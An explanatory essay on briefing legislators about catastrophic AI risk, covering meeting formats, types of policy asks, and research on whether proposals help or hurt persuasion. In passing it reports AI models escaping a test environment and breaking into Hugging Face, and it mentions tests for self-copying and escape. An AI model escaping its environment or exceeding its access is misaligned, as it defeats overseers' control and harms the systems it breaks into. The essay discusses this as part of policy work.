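# Policy proposals and awareness-raising in briefings on AI risk

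## What a briefing is and what counts as an ask

A briefing on AI risk is a short meeting in which an outsider informs officials or their staff about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Advocacy groups, researchers and AI companies brief legislators and their staff, ministers' offices and security officials. The gravest subject is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. Briefers usually tie this risk to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and to superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks).

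Briefers disagree about what to bring to a meeting. Some propose a specific law. Others practise awareness-raising, which means they want officials to understand the problem and take it seriously, but don't request a particular law. Advocates call whatever they request "the ask". They might ask an official to put a question to a minister, for example, or to sponsor a bill.

### Who sits in the room

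In the US Congress, a briefing is usually with a staffer, who works for a legislator or committee, handles an issue and often decides what the legislator sees. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes how these offices work. Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, while on a project with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. The typical roles in an office, from most to least influential, are chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, and interns and fellows. Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, but in some offices a trusted intern is the expert on a subject.

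These meetings are short. Jason Green-Lowe, writing in 2025 as executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a US advocacy group, reported 30-minute meetings about once a quarter with most of the staffers responsible for AI policy in the House and the Senate. Torres, who publishes printable material for meetings with legislators, divides a 30-minute meeting in a *Meeting Cheat Sheet* from April 2026 into two minutes for thanks and introductions, five for the scientists and executives who have voiced concern, seven for key concepts, eight for solutions, and the last eight for questions and the ask.

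Torres prepares three asks for those closing minutes, from smallest to largest. The first is that the office request further briefings, including a classified one from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The second is a prohibition on superintelligence under existing national security powers, and the third is an international treaty with an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Orpheus's briefings in 2023 were less structured. Orpheus invited questions first, outlined the risks and some high-level regulatory ideas, then stopped to see what the staffer wanted to know. Staffers asked about extinction, but also about deepfakes, innovation and competition with China.

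British briefers more often meet the legislator in person. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes the 45-minute session that she, usually with one colleague, gave for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Her later *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* lists 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, of which 126 were given directly to parliamentarians and 14 to staffers alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

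Small offices probably explain part of the difference. An MP typically employs three to five people, many of them busy with constituency cases, and some peers have no dedicated staff. A British briefer can therefore put the ask directly to the person who would sign the letter or table the question, while a briefer in Washington often depends on a staffer to pass it on. The briefing figures come from single organisations, so they cannot show how all briefings in either country run. ControlAI also reports more than 100 briefings in the United States since mid-2025, but it counts members of Congress and staff together.

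Advocacy groups also use formats other than the private meeting. CAIP held expert panels on AI and music, education or national security, mainly to meet staffers who did not yet know the group, and once brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to give staffers interactive demonstrations of AI risks. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti credits the group's work for a series of hearings where Canadian parliamentarians heard testimony on superintelligence. Companies also brief lawmakers. OpenAI and Anthropic met with a House committee in April 2026 about their advanced cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), and Representative Garbarino said that such contacts help make sure "Congress is asking the right questions."

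### Four kinds of proposal

Most specific proposals in this field belong to a few types. A reporting rule legally requires AI developers to tell government or the public about models, tests or incidents. The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wants one for incidents and near misses, according to Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. An evaluation mandate legally requires a model to be tested for dangerous abilities by the developer, an auditor or the state. CAIP proposed compulsory private audits of the most advanced systems, with a small government office that could block a release if it found the audit inadequate.

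A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Training computation is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is.

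A model bill is legislative text that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or adapt. ControlAI drafted the bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A model bill is a format that can contain any of the other rules. For example, the one CAIP first published in 2024 includes audits, duties on people who sell AI chips, and new liability for developers.

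### From no request to a drafted clause

Asks differ by degree, and a briefer can express the same worry at every degree. One example is the worry that government does not know what frontier developers are building. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has no legal power to demand access and depends on the developers' cooperation. The table shows seven ways to express this worry to a British legislator, with illustrative wording.

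| Form of the request | The worry in that form |
|---|---|
| No request | "Government sees inside a frontier model only when the company agrees to it." |
| Question or hearing | "Please ask the Secretary of State how her department keeps track of frontier models in training." |
| Signature | "Please sign a statement that ministers need to know what frontier developers are building." |
| Principle | "Developers should be open with government about the risks they find." |
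| Mechanism | "The law should make developers report large training runs and serious incidents to a regulator." |
| Number | "The duty should begin at 10^25 FLOP, with 72 hours to report an incident." |
| Clause | "A person who intends to train an AI model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Secretary of State before training begins." |

A parliamentary question takes a legislator little effort. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Questions (PQs)* defines it as a formal question from an MP or peer to a minister that seeks information or presses for action. An MP or peer takes a written question to the Table Office of their House, which checks it against the rules. Civil servants usually reply within three to ten working days, according to the Civil Service's *Minding your Ps and Qs* (2021). MPs asked more than 300 written questions per sitting day in the 2019–21 House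 of Commons, so a request for one more is easy to grant, but the question is also easy to overlook.

The answers still put the government's position on record. A written question in November 2025 was about what the science department was doing to monitor and regulate superintelligence. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied a week later that the subject was uncertain but that the possibility called for serious attention (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A question can also include a specific policy mechanism. In October 2025, the department was asked to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect public risk, and Narayan pointed to the AI Security Institute's voluntary work with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Spoken questions draw more attention. When Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked in the House of Lords in January 2026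 how the government planned to regulate superintelligent AI, a minister answered that its definition and feasibility were still under debate (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

American legislators can question AI companies directly. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October 2026, after the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

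What officials commit to by signing a statement depends on its wording. The 2023 CAIS statement, signed by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it mentions no law. ControlAI's statement for British parliamentarians opens with that warning and ends with a call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, so a legislator who signs it out of concern about the risk also endorses legislation, though not any specific provisions. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September 2026 letter that went much further, in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. The government replied that it did not support the bill.

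Principles attract agreement because they leave the hard choices open. One of Burnham's four proposed international guardrails for AI, which covers the worry in the table, is that developers should be open about what they know and quick to report incidents, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That wording doesn't specify who receives the reports, what counts as an incident or what happens to a company that stays silent. The Commons committee partly settled these points by calling for compulsory reporting, statutory access to models and a regulator with power to pause high-risk training. These proposals are specific enough for an official to act on or an opponent to reject.

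A numerical threshold specifies who a rule covers. CAIP's model bill would require wholesalers who sell at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter to report. A staffer can use that threshold to estimate how many firms would have to comply, and a firm can use it to work out whether it is one of them. Neither is possible with an ask like "Developers should report chip sales", which has no threshold.

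Practitioners use "concrete" in different senses. In the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, one participant describes a well-known set of proposals, including licensing and information security requirements, as a list of high-level ideas. For this commenter, a concrete proposal is close to the text of a bill, an amendment, an executive order or a treaty. Most of the rungs in the table are vague by that standard.

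These degrees are not strictly ordered, however. Sobel's bill is complete legislative text, but it defines superintelligence by what a system could do to national security, above all by its capacity to defeat human authorities, rather than by an amount of computation. Sponsors also don't always expect a finished bill to become law. Private members' bills, which legislators outside the government introduce, rarely pass and often raise awareness and put pressure on ministers, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes about this bill.

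Asks therefore vary in how precise they are and how much the official risks by granting them. A written question about compulsory testing is precise and carries almost no risk. Signing a statement that mentions human extinction can feel dangerous even when the statement is vague about remedies. García Martínez found that the first supporters were hard to win partly because taking a stance seemed riskier when few colleagues had done so.

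### Three positions

Green-Lowe argues for specific proposals because he thinks legislators probably won't know what advocates want from them unless the advocates can say exactly what Congress should do. CAIP accordingly chose a US tax status that lets a group campaign for particular laws and candidates. He also sees value in explanation, having been startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. But the explanation in his meetings supports a legislative request, and the group's stated mission is to get strong AI safety law through Congress.

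A commenter from the French group CeSIA observes that, among advocates, many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions. The commenter suggests that raising awareness of the different risks might therefore be more productive, and more urgent, than arguing for one policy. The commenter grants that pushing a policy has benefits, and CeSIA itself proposes red lines, limits that no AI system may cross, which it thinks even rival states could accept. On the scale above, red lines begin as a principle, and the commenter concedes that existing versions are mostly too vague to implement.

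ControlAI combines the two approaches in stages. García Martínez calls its British campaign a deliberate bet that the problem has to become common knowledge before anyone can solve it. From September 2024 the group briefed parliamentarians and sought their support for the campaign statement. As the parliamentarians came to understand the issue, the group turned the conversation to a prohibition on superintelligence. The bill followed in September 2026. The stages have been closer together in the United States, where ControlAI's briefings cover both the extinction risk and the need for a global prohibition. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that the group has already shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties.

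## Why officials ask what they should do

ControlAI began its British campaign by explaining the problem, and some listeners also wanted to know what they could do about it. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask for something practical, complaining, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She has since tried to bring up the available next steps earlier, because a huge problem can seem discouraging or irrelevant when no action is suggested.

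She compares superintelligence with ordinary constituency work. When buses don't serve part of a town, people can't get to their jobs, and the problem is specific enough for an MP to take up. Superintelligence feels distant by comparison, and no single lawmaker can steer it. Given how officials work, it is reasonable for them to ask "what can I do?"

### From a full desk to a request

Officials lack time. Akash Wasil, who writes as Orpheus in the dialogue by Orpheus and hath, found in his 2023 meetings that most staffers thought AI was very important but had many other priorities and hadn't been able to learn about it. They thanked him for answering basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build frontier models. California legislators are short of time too. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports interviews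 about health policy with 24 people, mostly legislators and legislative staff. Interviewees felt that legislators used non-partisan research mainly in policy committees and neglected it elsewhere in the process. The proposed remedies include more staff for each bill and more time to read bills.

An office this busy can seldom design a policy itself. Even a reporting rule takes a specialist weeks to write, because the author must make many detailed choices and check them against existing law. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, notes that the typical research project takes years, while a policymaker may have only weeks or months to champion an action. Offices therefore look to outsiders for the design. One commenter on Wasil's account, who tried to do AI policy work in Washington in 2018, writes that staffers get annoyed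 when people bring them an unfamiliar issue and expect them to come up with the solutions.

The official also needs an action that the office can take. Without one, concern tends to stay private. Wasil had expected disbelief, but many of the staffers he met seemed worried about extinction from AI. They were glad that someone else was thinking about it, but had no plans to work on it themselves and didn't expect their member of Congress to do so either.

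Having nothing to request has also been a problem for advocates. Another commenter recalls someone concerned about AI safety who was gaining influence inside government but left to do research because the people working on AI governance had no real requests for the federal government. This is a second-hand anecdote about one person, but it fits the commenter's impression that the field had few good policy requests in its earlier years. A different commenter thought this changed mainly when ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the subject prominent and officials suddenly began asking for concrete suggestions.

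### Senator Kennedy's question

On 16 May 2023, a U.S. Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, IBM's Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. The official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, contains an unusually clear example of an official asking for proposals.

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this may not stop Congress from rushing to regulate it in a harmful way, and that some part of the AI community could, deliberately or by accident, use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English.

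Montgomery started with transparency. Kennedy asked her what she meant by it, then who would do the governing, then which rules she had in mind. "This is your chance, folks, to tell us how to get this right," he told the panel. She answered that companies should disclose their training data and how their models perform, that the law should define the highest-risk uses of AI, and that companies should have to assess the impact of their systems. She pointed to the EU's AI Act, which outlaws some uses.

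Marcus proposed a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. He also wanted public funding for AI safety research and an agency with authority to monitor systems after release and recall them. Kennedy called the safety review "a good one" but added that he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

Altman's answer came closest to a regulatory scheme. He proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence. He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape into the wild, with independent auditors to check compliance. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy also asked him to send the details.

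This exchange gives some support to Green-Lowe's view that advocates must be able to say exactly what Congress should do. Kennedy had already accepted the danger for the sake of argument, so further warnings would not have answered him. He pressed the witness who spoke in general terms and encouraged those who named a mechanism, even one he doubted.

However, his assumptions about Congress support the other side. A legislator who does not understand a technology has little basis for choosing between a licence for large models and a ban on particular uses, and the panel was split on that choice. Montgomery had told the senators that existing regulators could do much of the work, while Altman and Marcus wanted a new agency. The next senator to speak, Mazie Hirono, said she couldn't envision a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman had to explain that he wanted to license the much more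 powerful systems he expected later, not the models of 2023. His proposal made little sense without that expectation.

Two of the three witnesses also worked for companies that the new rules would cover. An official who asks what rules to adopt will usually get an answer from someone, and if independent groups only describe the problem, the answer may come from companies.

### Matching the ask to the office

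A precise request is still useless if the person who receives it cannot carry it out. A backbench MP, who holds no government post, cannot change the law alone or instruct a regulator, so the useful requests are for things members can do individually, such as tabling a question, speaking in a debate or signing a letter. ControlAI's campaign statement worked partly because any member could support it without permission, and more than 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026.

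Committee work gives congressional staffers different options. Wasil describes the process in a reply to a commenter who criticised him for leaving committees out of his account. A new bill goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides which bills it discusses and for how long. A bill also needs at least one committee member to treat it as a priority, and many bills die because nobody does. No committee in Congress deals only with AI, but Wasil thinks a briefer can usually narrow the likely ones to between one and three in each chamber.

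A committee staffer can use a list of witnesses, questions for a hearing or an amendment to a bill already under discussion. Staffers for a member outside the committee have less use for an amendment, but their member can co-sponsor a bill or write to the chair. A briefer who gives both offices the same document will probably waste one of the meetings.

Security officials work in the executive branch, which can act more quickly than Congress, but Wasil notes that large changes such as a new agency or a licensing regime often need legislation. Altman's proposal for a licensing agency suited a senator, but an intelligence or defence official could do little with it except pass it upwards. That official could begin smaller steps without waiting for a vote, such as commissioning an assessment of what frontier models can do, revising the security terms in the department's own contracts or recommending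 that a superior use an existing legal power.

Some executive agencies publish their questions. Wasil's trip grew out of a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. His team's response was more than 20 pages long, and he later wished it had been much shorter. Halfway through his meetings, he started bringing a one-page printed summary of its ideas. The right format also depends on the reader. One study in the systematic review found that legislators and their staffers preferred different kinds of document.

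### Whether usable information changes what officials do

Practitioners' accounts show that officials ask what they should do, but can't show whether officials act on the answers. Researchers have tested this in several field experiments, none of them about AI.

The clearest success comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes a study run with a national association of municipalities, which included 1,818 mayors attending the association's 2016 convention. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue, and 37.9% of those invited came. An instructor presented trials of a simple policy, sending taxpayers letters that remind them to pay on time. She showed an example letter, explained which features made such letters effective, and gave the mayors a printed brief to take home.

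Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders. Among municipalities whose mayors had received no invitation, 31.7% did. Attending the session raised the rate by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Since the mayors who chose to attend may have been keener than the others, the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to allow for those who stayed away. Before scaling, the difference was only about 4 points. The 10.3-point estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points.

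Still, the effect was large for a session shorter than most committee hearings. Tax officials in the attending mayors' municipalities also held more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, which suggests that they had learned this from the mayors or their printed briefs.

However, almost every condition favoured action. Mayors had told the researchers that they wanted more tax revenue. Municipalities control their own tax enforcement, and a reminder letter is cheap, easy to send and hardly controversial. Few proposals about frontier models have these advantages. No one has run trials of a licensing regime that a briefer could present as the instructor presented the evidence on letters.

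Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the session mattered. The mayors might have responded just as well to a recommendation without evidence, or simply to learning that such letters existed. Either possibility would be encouraging for a briefer with a specific proposal, since it would mean that naming an action is enough. But neither would be much evidence of how well officials understood the reasons for it.

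In a separate experiment, the same team gave 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, a chance to buy the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Participants paid with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, giving up tickets worth about $36 on average. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all after seeing the results. Those who came to think better of the programmes because of the results were then willing to pay more for practical advice on running one. Advocates of awareness-raising would expect belief to come before demand for instructions in this way. But these officials had become more confident that a policy works, while briefers who want to build awareness first are trying to establish that a danger exists.

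Another experiment, in the US Congress, tested a service called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021, *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*). Its staff ask offices about their existing priorities, such as the opioid crisis, then match the offices with researchers who study the subject and help the two sides meet and stay in touch. Legislators randomly assigned to receive this help introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence, according to members of the team in Social Science Space's *Connecting Legislators and Researchers Leads to Policies Based on Scientific Evidence* (2024). Their staffers also reported that they valued research more.

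This setting is much closer to an AI briefing in Washington, but the service differs from advocacy in two ways. The researchers provide evidence and do not lobby, as the team stresses in *Helping Congress get the most from research* (2021). They also answer specific questions that offices already have, while an AI briefer usually introduces the subject as well as the answer. The 23% increase is in bills that refer to research, and those bills may still do things the researchers would oppose. Bills that include terms such as "longitudinal study" were 65% more likely to pass out of committee, according to *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* in Issues in Science and Technology. This is a correlation, and better-prepared offices may write bills that both cite research and pass out of committee.

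In an earlier pilot of the service, staff matched researchers with ten congressional offices, which made 79 requests for evidence on children and young people, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. The requests were for things such as briefs, speakers and policy analysis. Offices evidently want many kinds of help besides finished bills.

The least encouraging result for advocates comes from Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*. They ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two US state legislatures to test the common belief that lobbyists influence legislators by supplying policy expertise. They found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise affected either of two public measures of legislators' positions.

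Advocacy groups are more like these lobbyists than like a neutral research service, so the result should worry them. Briefings may still be useful, because a legislator can learn something, raise it with colleagues or ask a better question at a hearing without changing a public position. AI was also new to most of the offices Wasil visited, so their members may have had no position to change. State legislators hearing about more familiar matters could be harder to persuade.

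The experiments fit the explanation that officials use information when it serves a goal they already have and have the power to pursue. The Brazilian mayors wanted revenue and could send letters. The offices in Congress had chosen their own topics. The lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' experiment brought expertise to legislators who may not have been looking for it. But the studies also differ in country, type of official and outcome, and any of these could account for the different results. Preventing an AI catastrophe is also not yet a goal for many officials. None of these experiments tested whether a briefing can give them that goal, or whether a proposal helps or gets in the way.

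### How much a request for a draft proves

Wasil's most-quoted lesson is that lots of people asked him for draft legislation. They wanted to see the licensing regime he was describing written up as a short bill. He hadn't brought a draft and concluded that he should have, because people seem to take visitors with one more seriously. However, the requests are weaker evidence of demand than they appear.

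Staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors. Wasil points out that none of them would tell him he had wasted their time, which makes the meetings hard to assess. Asking to see a draft is an easy, friendly way to end a conversation. A staffer may also ask in order to test whether the visitor has thought the idea through, with no plans to use the text.

His own figures suggest that few of the requests could have led to a bill. Most offices had neither the capacity nor the interest to take the lead on AI, and only about 10% said they were considering introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Across 50 to 70 meetings, he counted roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance legislation.

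The commenter who tried policy work in 2018 is harsher, saying that a fifth of the members of Congress hold most of the power and that the weakest offices are the easiest to visit, because their staffers are there to make as many people as possible feel heard. The commenter adds that an office that receives a finished draft will rewrite the parts it dislikes or throw the whole thing away. The commenter had moved from domestic to foreign AI policy several years earlier and admits to not knowing how Congress makes AI policy, so the proportions are guesswork. But the commenter is right about selection. Wasil emailed technology staffers in bulk and met those who replied, and the people most willing to meet may not be the most able to act.

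Officials can also be wrong about what they and their colleagues will accept. When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to MPs and staffers, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but the number of signatures proved them wrong. Officials' requests for draft bills may be an equally poor guide to what they will introduce.

Officials ask for basic information as well as solutions. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met the director of a member's district office in April 2025 and was asked for materials to help explain what a data centre is. A proposal for a compute threshold would be of little use to someone who needs that kind of help.

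Wasil gave more weight to actions that took the staffer some effort. Some staffers sent him work their offices were drafting. Others introduced him to colleagues, kept sending questions after the meeting or wanted to work on proposals with him. A few introduced him to members of Congress, two members in all. These cases were a minority, but he believes most of the trip's impact came from them. He later passed several of these contacts to the founder of CAIP, which was then being set up, and he helped CAIP draft legislation.

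## How attaching a solution changes belief in the problem

An official who asks for a solution may take the problem less seriously after hearing one. Advocates who leave proposals out of their first briefings worry that listeners who dislike a remedy will doubt the danger, and that proposals will divide people who agree about the danger. Psychologists have tested how remedies affect belief in a problem, but on topics such as climate change, crime and COVID-19 rather than AI. The evidence on whether proposals divide coalitions is looser and comes mostly from the open letters and statements that AI researchers and executives have signed since 2023.

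### Disliking the remedy and doubting the danger

Republicans in the United States are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argued that part of this scepticism comes from dislike of the remedies usually discussed alongside the science, such as regulation, and not from a different attitude to the danger itself. They tested the idea in four studies, three on environmental problems and one on crime.

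In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. They then evaluated a policy response that emphasised either government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or the free market, for example through innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 55% of those who read about the free-market policy believed that temperatures would rise by at least the stated amount, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

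Liberals reacted similarly when they disliked the proposed solution. In the crime experiment, participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the solution was looser gun laws. Campbell's explanation is that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Climate change may harm someone decades from now, but a tax or a gun law affects people sooner and may conflict with their values.

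A briefer who warns a Republican staffer about AI and then proposes a federal licensing agency is doing much the same thing as the researchers who offered Republicans a carbon tax. If solution aversion works the same way with AI, the staffer may leave the meeting less convinced of the danger than if the briefer had proposed something else. A Democratic staffer might react similarly to a plan that relied on companies to police themselves.

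The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each, so after the researchers divided people by party and remedy, each percentage rested on at most a few dozen answers. Campbell and Kay noted that larger samples would give a clearer picture. A more important problem for briefers is that the 22% and the 55% both come from people who read about a remedy. Regulation may have lowered belief, the free market may have raised it, or both. If regulation lowered belief, a briefer might do better with no proposal, but if the market policy raised it, a well-chosen proposal might work better than none.

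To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that heard only the warning. The experiment in *Controversy matters* is a useful model, although it studied the credibility of scientists. Some participants read a newspaper article in which a scientist described a danger such as flu or severe weather. Others read the same information with a call for a law, either to warn the public or to regulate and mandate solutions. A similar experiment on AI risk with congressional staffers would directly test the case for withholding a proposal.

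On Think Tanks' *Solution Aversion* applies Campbell and Kay's work to policy institutes and warns that people who accept a problem may deny it once they see the institute's solution. Campbell and Kay's percentages don't show anyone changing their mind, because they compare different people who read about different remedies.

### The pandemic and neutral issues

Researchers from Texas Tech University and SUNY Buffalo tested solution aversion again in *Not My Pandemic*. In September 2020, 438 American adults, about half of them Republicans, watched a one-minute video about COVID-19. One version stressed strict government policies and the other market competition. Both ended with the same expert forecasts of 280,000 US deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own estimates for each case.

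Conservatives gave higher estimates after the market video than after the government video, but this pattern was significant only when the estimates were for people following the guidelines. Strong supporters of free markets showed a similar pattern only when the estimates were for people ignoring the guidelines. Liberals' estimates did not depend on the video, but they were less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines after the market video. The study is a partial replication by an independent team, and its online sample was not nationally representative.

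The researchers left specific solutions out of both videos so that participants' views on particular measures, such as masks, would not affect the results. This suggests that briefers may not avoid solution aversion just by leaving out a bill. Someone who tells a conservative staffer only that "government has to get a grip on this" has already indicated the kind of remedy they want.

AI differs from climate change, over which Americans had been divided by party for years before these experiments. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) used issues on which liberals and conservatives were not initially divided. In four experiments, pairing such issues with liberal or conservative solutions led the two sides to disagree about how important the issues were. People who disliked a solution played the problem down, and people who liked it exaggerated the problem. The second tendency,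 called solution attraction, can mislead briefers. A staffer who has always wanted to restrain technology companies may agree warmly that AI is dangerous because they like the proposal, and the briefer may mistake this for understanding.

One of the experiments also supported a role for the zero-sum belief that one party can gain only if the other loses. AI policy is susceptible to this kind of thinking. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examine how partisan conflict entered it. The first widely known proposals may therefore influence which party comes to regard catastrophic risk as its issue, even if they fail.

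Kafka and Campbell advise people to offer several solutions rather than hide the ones they have. This comes first in the practical advice listed in Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About*, a newsletter about their appearance on a podcast. If there is only one solution, a listener who dislikes it can easily reject the whole issue. A briefer could describe a reporting rule, private audits and legal liability as different ways to deal with the same danger, then ask which the office finds most promising. Nobody has tested whether audits or liability would appeal to conservatives in the way that green technology did.

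Listeners may also infer a remedy when a briefer doesn't offer one. Public debate had already linked climate change to regulation, so Republicans outside Campbell and Kay's laboratory could make the connection without being told. AI risk now has well-known proposed remedies too, including a pause in development and a ban on superintelligence. An official who hears a warning about extinction with no proposal may assume that the briefer wants one of these. In that case, a briefer who favours a modest reporting rule would do better to mention it.

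### A trial that attached an opinion to a policy brief

Outside psychology laboratories, the closest test of attaching a recommendation is a randomised trial of a policy brief, a short document that presents research in plain language for people who influence policy. For *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012), Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues emailed invitations to more than 75,000 people, most of them subscribers to research newsletters on international development, and 807 joined by completing a first survey.

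The brief summarised a review of farming programmes intended to improve children's nutrition in developing countries, such as home gardens and crops bred to contain more nutrients. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received only the three-page brief. The second received the brief and an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, an expert who had co-written the review. The third received the same two documents, but with the opinion piece credited to an unnamed research fellow. The control group received an unrelated brief about progress on global development goals.

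This design separates the effect of an opinion from the effect of a famous name. It is also relevant to briefings, because the researchers used "opinion" for an author's own view of what the findings mean for policy. Participants answered questions about their beliefs and planned actions right after reading, one week later, and three months later.

The brief had little effect on readers who already held strong beliefs about the programmes, but it helped some readers with no prior beliefs to form accurate ones. *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), a journal article on the experiment, likewise found that some readers formed an opinion but found no evidence that prior beliefs changed. Attaching the opinion made no apparent difference to beliefs, but it did affect what people did. IDS's *Exploring the impact of research communications* lists the importance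 of the messenger for readers' intended actions among the main findings.

In the trial, adding a view about policy didn't damage readers' beliefs about the evidence, which is mildly reassuring for someone who wants to bring a proposal. But solution aversion would not predict damage here, because few people feel that a home garden threatens their values, while many feel that way about a carbon tax or a ban on a technology. The trial therefore suggests that recommendations don't harm belief when they are uncontroversial, but few proposals about frontier models are uncontroversial.

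The results on action suggest that people may act on a problem before they understand it, which complicates a common assumption among advocates of awareness-raising that officials must understand it first. Beynon and colleagues began with a model in which a reader engages with the message, forms a belief and then acts, but they concluded that readers can skip steps. Someone may forward a brief to a colleague without believing it or reading it closely. Beynon, Gaarder and colleagues (2012), in *Passing on the Hot Potato*, make the same point by describing the effect of a brief as non-linear. Congressional offices probably contain many such shortcuts, because a legislative correspondent can send a one-page summary to the legislative director without holding any view on extinction.

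The sample limits how far these findings extend to legislators. Participants chose to join, 80% held a master's degree or a PhD, and 60% worked for aid organisations or NGOs. They reported their own actions, and the review offered little to act on because it found too little good evidence about children's nutrition. Research to Action (2012) acknowledged that these were not the people research organisations most want to influence. Still, the difference between readers with and without prior beliefs is relevant to AI because many officials have not yet formed a view on catastrophic risk. The first briefing they receive may therefore matter more than later ones, for better or worse.

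### What state legislators opened

One experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), did involve both AI and legislators. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning six versions of the email. Each version used a story, expert information or, as the control, basic background about the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI.

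Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes emails that invited legislators to a December webinar. Some contained a story about competition between the United States and China, and others a story about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert versions offered neutral information with fact sheets. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, registrations and attendance.

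Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control, and stories by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics also did as well as emails about competition among legislators from both parties. These are relative increases, so even a 34% rise can be small in absolute terms when few people respond to unsolicited email.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, and so did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. The second result fits the policy-brief trial, in which only readers without an existing view learned something. Legislators new to a subject may be more open to explanation than colleagues who have already passed a law on it.

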